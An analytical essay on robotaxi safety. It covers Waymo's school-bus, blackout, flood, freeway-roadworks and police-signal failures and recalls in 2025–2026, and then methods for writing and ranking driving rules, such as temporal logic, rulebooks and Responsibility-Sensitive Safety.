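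On expected harm alone, Waymo had a good case for refusing the suspension, and a better one than it made publicly. By its own figures, its cars avoid one injury crash about every 320,000 miles. If the suspension had removed 50,000 miles a week in Austin, and people had made the same trips with human drivers, there would have been an extra injury crash every six or seven weeks. By comparison, Waymo's cars made 1.5 illegal passes of school buses a week. At one death per 12 million passes, they would kill a child less than once in 100,000 years, or less than once in 100 years if each pass were 1,000 times as dangerous as a human driver's.

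The calculation leaves out children who are injured but survive, and the mileage is invented. Without Waymo, some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. A human driver's typical illegal pass may be much less dangerous than some of Waymo's. Many people probably pass the bus on the far side of a wide road, or just as the stop arm begins to move, whereas one of Waymo's cars drove on while a student was still in the road. Even so, the extra crashes, which the district's letter doesn't mention, matter to anybody who judges the suspension by total injuries.

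The district could answer that the duty to wait applies whenever a bus has its signals on. Children learn to cross when the bus has stopped traffic, and a child at the curb can't tell whether an approaching car belongs to a fleet that usually stops. On this view, the district doesn't need to know how many buses Waymo's cars handled correctly, just as nobody would excuse a driver who ran one school bus's stop arm because he had waited for the last thousand.

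The demand for a guarantee goes too far, though, because no driver can give one. The district doesn't ask human drivers to stay off the roads in the mornings, although they commit nearly all the violations. Its police made a better argument, about repeat offences. Assistant chief Travis Pickford admitted to FOX 7 Austin that 24 violations look like "a small drop in the bucket". But about 98% of the people who got a citation in the first semester did not get a second one.

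The comparison is not quite fair, since a fleet meets as many buses as hundreds of private drivers and will get proportionally more citations. It is still worth taking seriously because all the cars run the same software. Citations are meant to change how drivers behave, and they seem to have worked for most people in Austin, but Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a dozen citations, two letters from the district's lawyers, a software update and a recall.

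Sneed told NewsNation that people who care about students' safety should stop doing what they know from documented cases is dangerous. A company could follow this principle without achieving a failure rate of zero. It could accept that unknown faults will turn up, but once it knows that its cars repeatedly mishandle a situation, keep them out of that situation until it has evidence that the repair works.

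By that standard, Waymo's refusal is hard to defend after the mid-December violations. By then the company knew its cars were still passing stopped buses after the update, and it could have removed nearly all of the exposure by changing when or where they drove. The bus on East Oltorf Street stopped at 7:55 a.m., well within the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to operate.

Without fully suspending service, Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus routes at those times, or programmed them to wait behind any stopped school bus until it moved, regardless of what a remote agent said. Either measure would have kept most of the service running and preserved most of its reduction in crashes.

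## Power failure, floods, closed lanes and police signals: Waymo, 2025 to 2026

Waymo refused to take its cars off Austin's streets during school hours, but it has kept them out of other situations they handled badly. In 2026 it restricted where they could drive in heavy rain and took them off freeways more than once. It also had trouble with a power failure that darkened traffic signals across San Francisco and with police officers directing traffic by hand, both of which are harder to plan around. A single car seldom encounters any of these situations, except for freeway roadworks.

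### San Francisco without traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), that was nearly a third of the local customers of the utility PG&E. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

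Drivers should treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

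City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing in March. They cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it was probably counting stoppages, since Waymo's fleet had about 1,000 cars and one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

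At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the state's utilities commission in January that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). That may be true, but the number of instances is a poor measure of the harm when one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

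Waymo's cars did harm through caution, by staying stopped when they could have driven on. A careful designer would want a single car in doubt to stop and request help, as each of these did. The harm in Cruise's 2023 case had the opposite cause, because the robotaxi moved when it should have stayed where it was. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith cites the cars that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes as evidence that SAE's vocabulary should set a floor for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. He has sought this change for four years.

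### Correlated rarity

An event that is rare for each car can still affect much of the fleet in the same hour. One car waiting at a dark traffic signal is a nuisance, but hundreds waiting at once can jam a city. An average rate does not show when such events happen together.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year. On average, one car is stuck at any moment. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once is roughly one in 10 million. If they all get stuck during the same 9 hours, the average is still one, so the average alone doesn't show that 1,000 cars are blocking the streets at once during those hours.

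A company that relies on averages can also misjudge how many agents it needs. Suppose the 1,000 cars normally send 20 questions an hour and each takes an agent two minutes. Five agents can then answer 150 an hour, more than seven times the usual demand. If a power failure makes 300 cars ask at about the same time, 225 are still waiting after half an hour, and the last one waits two hours. Yet those 300 questions add less than 0.2% to the year's total of about 175,000.

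The sum for expected harm gives each failure a fixed severity, so it needs adjusting when many cars fail at once. A single stalled car might delay a few drivers until somebody moves it. If 60 cars stall, they all need the same tow trucks and hotline, so each does more harm than it would alone. A developer should therefore treat "much of the fleet is stuck at once" as a separate situation, with its own exposure and severity. Axios raised the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews during an earthquake, flood or fire. Such a disaster could stop the cars when more people than usual need an ambulance.

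Waymo changed the checks. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said at the hearing that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should shorten the queue, but it has two weaknesses. The alert may have to reach the cars over a cellular network that has also failed, and the cars will be more decisive at dark intersections, where police are likely to be directing traffic by hand, as they were on December 20.

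A car could also stop waiting after a time limit and pull over to the curb, or go when its turn comes, even if no message got through. The limit would have to work differently at a school bus, where the car should keep waiting whether or not an agent answers. Requiring a second agent to agree might have helped at Austin's school buses, but doing so at every dark signal would double the agents' work during an outage.

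Waymo could have stopped sending cars into the blackout area sooner. A company representative said Waymo did not pause service immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a good reason to finish trips in progress, but not to start new ones.

On April 28, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for automated vehicles that give emergency officials more control (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark off an area electronically, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Such an order deals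 with correlated failures better than an agent who answers one car at a time, because it reaches every car in the area.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and kept going.

According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. The software detected the danger but responded incorrectly, so more training data on what floods look like would not have been enough to fix the defect.

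Slowing down is sensible in many uncertain situations because it gives the sensors more time and avoids a sudden stop, which can cause a rear-end crash on a fast road. On a flooded road, it helps only if the car then stops or establishes that the water is shallow. Even at low speed, a car that drives into deep water can lose control, the risk Waymo named in the filing.

In response to this single event, Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on May 6 for 3,791 driving systems. Nobody was hurt, and the event was very rare given the half a million trips a week that Waymo reported at the time. However, all 3,791 systems had the same defect, so any of the cars might have done the same at the next flood.

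Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD), excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This restriction did not change how the cars respond to water. A Waymo spokesperson said the company was limiting access to places where flash floods might occur, and service in San Antonio remained temporarily suspended (IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and was still developing the final one. In its recall letter, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

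Such a restriction suits floods fairly well, because forecasters can warn of heavy rain and maps can show which roads tend to flood. But the April restriction was apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower ones, which the recall did not cover.

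### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars started driving into roadworks. The dates and numbers up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the later ones come from press reports on the second freeway recall, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
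| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls 3,871 systems and updates their software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Waymo narrows the ODD on November 6 to reduce exposure to freeway closures |
| November 9 | 3 | California bans Waymo from freeways; Waymo suspends freeway driving nationwide and recalls 4,488 systems |

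In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. One passenger there, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and sometimes it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the school bus fault, the software had put keeping out of the way above the duty to wait. On the freeway, avoiding the roadworks and avoiding other hazards were both safety aims, so an instruction to put safety before convenience would not have settled which came first.

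The software update addressed both causes. Waymo improved the car's recognition of roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down if it detects that it may already be in them. The last change is a safeguard in case the first two fail. Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on June 17, before it had finished the update, and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. Holt (2026) had reported the return by July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

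Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes 11 times in October and November, according to the new recall documents cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The count starts on October 1, so it doesn't show whether the cars stayed out of closed lanes all summer. On November 5, three robotaxis entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's report *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. These entries are probably among the first eight.

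On November 6 a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a "traffic break", patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that crews ahead can clear debris or a crash. A driver can respond safely to this manoeuvre without knowing its name. Hogan was confused the first time he met a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

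The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. The agency said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May. Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways altogether.

### Removing exposure instead of improving behaviour

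A company can narrow the ODD within hours to keep cars out of a situation they handle badly, while engineers may need months to change how the cars behave. ISO 21448 allows such restrictions. But a car that ends up in the situation anyway will behave as badly as before, so the safety benefit depends on how reliably the company can keep cars out.

Three Waymo cars still entered closed sections of road on November 9, three days after the company narrowed its operational design domain (ODD). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that they drove through sections coned off for roadworks. Waymo has not publicly explained how they got past the restriction, but the restriction's stated purpose was only to reduce the cars' exposure to closures.

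Road authorities announce many lane closures in advance, so a company can route its cars around them. But a crew may set out its cones early, move them or close a different lane, and a crash can close a lane without notice. The car then has to recognise the closure itself, which Waymo's cars had failed to do.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the fleet meets 100 closures, 95 of which are on a list. The cars enter 1% of the listed closures, where the map warns them, and 20% of the others:

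entries before the restriction = 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.95

entries after avoiding every listed closure = 5 × 0.2 = 1

The restriction removes 95% of the exposure but only about half of the entries, because the closures that remain are the ones the cars handle worst.

This is worse when rare events are correlated. If the Burlingame cars are counted, 18 of the year's 24 entries happened on four days. Robotaxis running the same software on the same stretch of freeway can all make the same mistake in one night, so a single closure missing from a list could account for all three entries on November 9. The restriction may therefore have prevented many other entries, but that would not have protected a road worker in a closure that cars still entered.

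Keeping the cars off all freeways is far more reliable than keeping them out of closed freeway lanes. Freeways are fixed and mapped, so the software can avoid them without having to recognise a cone. A restriction works well when the company can identify the forbidden condition without relying on the ability that failed. By that standard, the restrictions on flood-prone roads fall somewhere between the other two.

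The wider ban has bigger drawbacks, though. Rides to the airport or across town can take much longer, and the cars spend that time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Some passengers will choose a human driver who takes the freeway. The ban reduces exposure to freeway roadworks but increases exposure to other dangers, so the total harm could rise or fall.

Even this ban depends on the company controlling where its cars go. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car would have to disobey the officer, leave its ODD, or stop and block the diversion. So a car may still need a safe way to behave in places where it is never supposed to be.

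In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counts the spring of 2026 as the third time that a quick fix by the company had failed. After the six entries in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and let the cars return. Seven more entries followed within a month. Quick fixes are still worth making, since a partial restriction is better than none while engineers work on the software. But the wider restriction should stay in place until there is good evidence that the narrower one works.

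The DMV will not consider letting Waymo's cars back on freeways until the company shows that they can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. This exposes the software to closed lanes, and the specialists can correct its mistakes more easily if they keep watching the road, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not do.

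### An officer out of sight

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo came to an intersection where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account in the filing for recall 26E087. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

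The car was supposed to stay where it was until the officer let it go. It recognised the signal and obeyed at first, but it seems to have treated the order as lasting only while the officer was in view. Uber's software made a similar error in 2018, when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases the software discarded useful information, although nothing on the road had made it out of date.

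Losing sight of a police officer behind traffic is not evidence that the officer's order to wait has ended. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability that the order still stands, and a truck then passes between the car and the officer. The truck blocks the view whether or not the order still stands, so by Bayes' rule the probability should stay at 95%. If the truck moves on and the officer has left, that is evidence that the order has ended, and the software can lower the probability.

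A rule to wait until the officer waves the car on would also need an exception, because the officer might signal while the truck is blocking the car's view, or walk away. The car would then wait indefinitely, like the cars at San Francisco's dark traffic lights. It could instead look again once its view is clear and, if the officer has gone, ask a remote agent.

A clear-looking intersection is also a weak reason to go, as it was for Tesla's rolling stops. The Waymo could not see the vehicle behind the obstruction. An officer standing in the intersection may see what a waiting car can't, so the order to stop matters most when the car's view is poor.

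This was probably a corner case under the definition in Rahmani and colleagues' survey. Police direct traffic at big events and during outages, and at a busy intersection something will often pass between an officer and a waiting car. Both conditions are ordinary enough for a designer to expect, and they are likely to occur together because officers direct traffic where it is heavy.

Waymo took much longer to deal with this fault than with the flood. It began updating the cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It filed the recall on November 19, more than six months after the crash, compared with 16 days for the flood. AutoSpies attributes the filing's timing partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis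 should handle manual traffic control. If so, part of the work was deciding what the cars should do, which was necessary before anyone could judge whether they behaved correctly.

Narrowing the ODD in the meantime would have been difficult. A company can avoid announced events, but officers also step into the road after crashes and power failures, and the company can't know in advance where those will happen.

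### Unusual circumstances and no injuries

Waymo attributed the entries into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances and said the entries had caused no collisions or injuries. The first claim is about how often cars meet such situations, and the second is about the harm so far.

Roadworks are common, and TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls them "a daily feature of American freeways". Waymo may have meant that a particular arrangement of cones, signs and traffic was unusual, but a driver has to stay out of a closed lane whatever the arrangement.

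The chance that a robotaxi will drive into a closed freeway lane when it reaches the cones matters more to road workers than the failure rate per trip. It is also much higher, because most trips never pass one. If the fleet still made half a million trips a week in the autumn, the 11 entries came to about one in 260,000 trips. If one trip in 1,000 passed a closed lane (an invented share), the cars entered it about once in 260 encounters.

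The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring. If nearly one entry in four led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The true share is probably much lower, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding people and vehicles, but 11 cases are too few to establish that. They also don't show how severe a collision would be. A car at 60 mph has nearly six times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and the people behind the cones are often on foot.

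Regulators based their case on potential harm, so they didn't need to show that anyone had been hurt. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". This reasoning considers both how severe a crash could be and the fact that the cars repeated the error. NHTSA likewise wrote of the June recall that driving at speed through freeway roadworks increases the potential for collisions.

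Waymo's own decisions followed much the same reasoning, regardless of what it told reporters. It recalled 3,791 systems after a single empty car drove into a flood. It also recalled its freeway-capable cars in June and what appears to be its whole fleet in November. A spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo would have had little reason to issue these recalls if it had thought a problem could be ignored because it was rare and had injured no one.

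Waymo's defenders can object that regulators are paying too much attention to one kind of failure. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that the cars' crash rate per million miles was falling, and each trip that moves to a human driver gives up some of Waymo's safety advantage. This is a serious argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but a weaker one against a freeway-only ban, because the DMV still allowed the cars on ordinary streets, where Waymo has built most of its safety record.

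Hogan defends the pause by saying that even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable. Applied generally, that standard would ban every car, including those with human drivers. The DMV had a narrower reason for the pause, since it knew of a specific failure that had come back after a recall and two rounds of restrictions. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a remedy that would let its cars return to the freeway as of November 30, 2026.

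## Ranking the rules: how to write a requirement that holds in rare situations

Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes partly concerned which of two aims the software prioritized, a problem that better recognition of buses or cones would not have solved. Some researchers therefore want developers to write driving duties as formulas and rank them, so that a duty carries the same weight in a situation that arises once a year as in one that arises every minute.

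### The stop-sign duty as a formula

In words, the duty is that whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign, it must already have been at rest there. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can express this in one line:

G (passes the line → O (at rest at the line))

G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in the brackets holds at every moment of the drive. The arrow means "if ... then". O stands for "once" and means that something was true at some earlier moment.

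The formula doesn't include probability, mileage or the number of stop signs, so a car that rolls through a stop sign breaks the rule whether it meets one a year or twenty a day. Whenever the car isn't passing a stop line, it complies automatically.

A usable version has to be more exact. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote rules for German intersections, using the traffic regulations, court decisions and advice from lawyers. With the names spelled out, their stop-sign rule is

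G ((passes the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬active traffic light) → O (G[0, 3 s] (stop line ahead ∧ at rest)))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The interval after the second G limits "always" to three seconds, so the car must at some point have stood still for that long with the line in front of it. In their tests, "ahead" means within 1 metre, and "at rest" allows a speed of up to 0.1 metres per second for measurement error. The researchers chose the three seconds themselves. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, which *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) also puts into temporal logic, requires drivers to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap, but sets no minimum time.

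Writing the rule as a formula forces a developer to state every exception. To permit Tesla's rolling stop, an engineer would have to add its conditions to the formula, where a colleague or a regulator could read them. A formula also exposes gaps. As written, the German formula doesn't require the earlier stop to have been at the same line, so it would allow a car that stopped at one sign to roll through the next. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by checking one intersection at a time.

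In a test on recordings of real traffic at two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied with the rule. Most of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. But most of the vehicles counted never came to the stop sign and so complied automatically. Among those the rule did apply to, more than a fifth broke it. The formula ignores exposure, meaning how often the situation arises, but a compliance rate calculated over all traffic depends on it.

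The German rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view of the intersection. The same language could still express the duty in Waymo's crash of May 2026, when a car moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped it:

G (officer signals stop → (at rest W released))

The operator W, sometimes called "weak until", means the car stays at rest until somebody releases it, or forever if nobody does. The developer still has to define "released" to cover cases such as an officer who has left.

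### Weighing and ranking

A formula states a duty but doesn't settle what happens when the duty competes with another aim. A common way to plan a car's path is to give each fault a penalty and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose that passing a school bus's stop arm costs 100 points and each second of delay costs 1:

| Expected wait | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | A planner that weighs | A planner that ranks the stop first |
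|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | 100 | Waits | Waits |
| 90 seconds | 90 | 100 | Waits | Waits |
| 180 seconds | 180 | 100 | Passes | Waits |

If most stops take less than 100 seconds, the weighing planner nearly always waits and builds up a good record. It breaks the rule only during rare, long stops, when a child may need more time than usual. For example, it might pass the bus while the driver helps a child in a wheelchair to board.

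A planner that ranks its rules compares the options on the duty to stop first and considers delay only if they tie, so no delay, however long, can outweigh that duty. Waymo's school bus remedy made this kind of change when it stopped ranking moving out of the way above staying still.

A developer could instead raise the penalty for passing to 10,000 points, so that only a wait of nearly three hours would outweigh it. This would still be weaker than a ranking if the planner multiplies the penalty by the chance that the bus's signals are on. If the software wrongly puts that chance at 1%, the expected penalty drops back to 100.

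Penalties do have the advantage of speed. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics that plans a new path ten times a second. A strict ranking would require the controller to solve several optimisation problems in sequence each time. Instead, it sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency) with very different penalties and solves a single problem, typically in 28 milliseconds. The researchers acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

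Their penalties also rise with the square of the violation, so small violations are barely penalised. For example, if the weight is 10,000, the penalty is 10,000 points for exceeding a limit by 1 unit but only 1 point for exceeding it by 0.01 units.

In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules about as often as the human drivers in the recordings, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. Like Waymo's overall crash record, this average does not show weaknesses in particular situations. The controller's compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface.

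### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known method of ranking rules, which was developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. In a rulebook, each rule scores a possible outcome by how badly it violates that rule, with 0 for full compliance. The rulebook also defines which rules outrank which. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

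Scoring how badly each option breaks a rule helps a car choose when every option breaks one. If a speed-limit rule counts the seconds spent above the limit, a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. If a collision rule measures the energy transferred to human bodies, a car that can't avoid hitting somebody will still brake. Uber's test car in Tempe was not designed to minimize the harm from a collision it couldn't avoid.

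A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of protecting property and protecting animals. Developers can resolve such pairs themselves, within the limits that the ranked rules set.

Censi and colleagues use the example of a car that comes up behind an obstacle, such as a parked truck, to show how much the order of the rules matters. The car can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. Getting stuck is the worst result in their example, so the car doesn't stop. It squeezes past if keeping in lane outranks keeping clear of obstacles, and crosses the boundary if the order is reversed. They also rank avoiding a collision above staying on the correct side of a double solid line, so a car may cross the line when it has no time to stop.

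Applying the truck example to a school bus would be dangerous. If a rulebook put "don't get stuck" above "wait for the stop arm", the car would pass the bus every time the bus blocked the road, however little time that saved. A mistaken ranking can make the car behave wrongly in every such situation, while a mistaken weight still leaves some in which it behaves correctly.

Another of their experiments raises a harder question about which rule should rank highest. A nuTonomy research car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planner suddenly receives data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car. One is in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic. Stopping at the permitted braking limit takes about 13 metres, so the car can't avoid a collision. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because that gives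 it more distance to slow down. If the rulebook ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A manufacturer may prefer the second ranking for legal reasons, but the people in the vehicles would probably prefer the slower crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Fault is also central to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal model behind Mobileye's aim of zero crashes caused by its own cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical standard that anyone could inspect. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules are meant to allow assertive driving but forbid aggressive driving, and would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them.

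The rule for following another car shows how RSS treats rare events. The rear car must keep a gap large enough to stop in even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars are doing 15 metres per second (34 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 26 metres.

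The rule applies regardless of how often the car in front brakes that hard. Aviation regulators usually treat fog in much the same way. But frequency can still affect which numbers people choose. If a few cars can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap should be nearly 3 metres longer, and a developer who assumes a maximum of 8 has decided that those cars are too rare to plan for.

Other researchers have checked part of the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS don't collide in the longitudinal direction, which covers cases like the one above. The proof depends on the model's assumptions about braking and response times.

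RSS doesn't replace the traffic code either. Maierhofer and colleagues object that its rules have no basis in national law. A car could keep every safe distance RSS requires and still drive past a school bus's extended stop arm when nobody is in its way.

### Who decides the order?

Ranking settles conflicts only after somebody has found them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal traffic rules on a computer to search for pairs that conflict before a car meets them. Such a search could have flagged Waymo's conflict between making way for a bus and waiting for it. But the number of combinations grows quickly as rules are added. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, while their production software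 had about 15.

The right order may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, but treats any one ordering as only a baseline. It also proposes deriving suitable priorities from data. That could work for comfort, but it is risky for duties that drivers neglect. A system that learned its priorities from the many drivers who roll through empty intersections might rank saving time above stopping.

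Censi and colleagues think that regulators should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers should choose only the details. This would prevent a company from quietly reordering the rules when one became inconvenient. Setting the priorities would not be easy, since Censi and colleagues consider every priority below human safety open to discussion.

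### Rules that trap the car

If no delay can outweigh the rule against running a red light, a car at a light that never changes will wait there forever. A planner that weighs delay against the rule would eventually go, which is the best argument for it. But it would also run a working light with a very long red phase, because it considers only how long the car has waited, not whether the light is broken.

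A written exception can distinguish between the two. Several US states let motorcyclists cross on red, with care, if the signal has failed to detect them and they have waited long enough. A similar rule for cars could require a full stop, a minimum wait, evidence that other directions have had green while this one hasn't, and a clear intersection. The German formula already has such an exception, because a switched-off traffic light no longer cancels the stop sign.

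Such exceptions depend on what has happened at the intersection, not on how rarely it happens. They are also public, unlike Tesla's exception for rolling stops. A developer can't foresee them all, so the car needs a general response for when it is stuck, such as asking a remote agent for help. But hundreds of cars asking at once can cause problems, as happened during San Francisco's power failure.

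Delay can also do serious harm, as when a stalled car holds up an ambulance. A rulebook can therefore rank blocking an ambulance as a danger to people, well above ordinary delay. The developer then has to decide whether a car may pass a school bus's stop arm to let an ambulance through. It probably shouldn't if children may be crossing, but it could pull over without passing the bus.

### Rules the car can't see

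A rule can't help if the software doesn't recognize that it applies. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, ranking the duty to wait first would have changed nothing if Waymo's software had still accepted the remote agent's wrong answer.

The developer can write the duty to cover cases of doubt, so that the car waits unless it has good evidence that the signals are off. Suppose the car must wait whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds 0.1%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, there was still an 8% chance that they were on after an agent answered "No", so the car would have waited.

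The cut-off is necessary because every trip carries some chance of hitting somebody. Under a strict ranking whose top rule is to minimise that chance, a car would never leave the depot, since no benefit to passengers could outweigh even a one-in-a-billion risk. A developer therefore has to say when the chance is low enough to move on to the next rule. This allows some failures, but the 0.1% cut-off can apply to each encounter with a school bus, however rare those encounters are.

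Ranking would therefore help with only some of the failures in this history. A rule to stop before water of unknown depth could have prevented Waymo's car in San Antonio from driving on after it detected the flood. Uber's software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a rule that protected only pedestrians would not have applied to her. A rule against hitting any object would have applied, but the software also failed to predict her path in time.

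### Rules in learned systems

A trained network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no identifiable place that stores the stop-sign rule, so nobody can look up the rule's rank. Training can also weaken rules that rarely apply. If a network learns from its average error over all examples, and a rule matters in only one example out of 100,000, the network can break that rule every time with hardly any effect on the average.

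*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measures how well planners follow 34 kinds of traffic sign in simulation. Its 29 scenario types count equally towards the overall score, however common the sign is on real roads. In some, the sign forbids the shortest route. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

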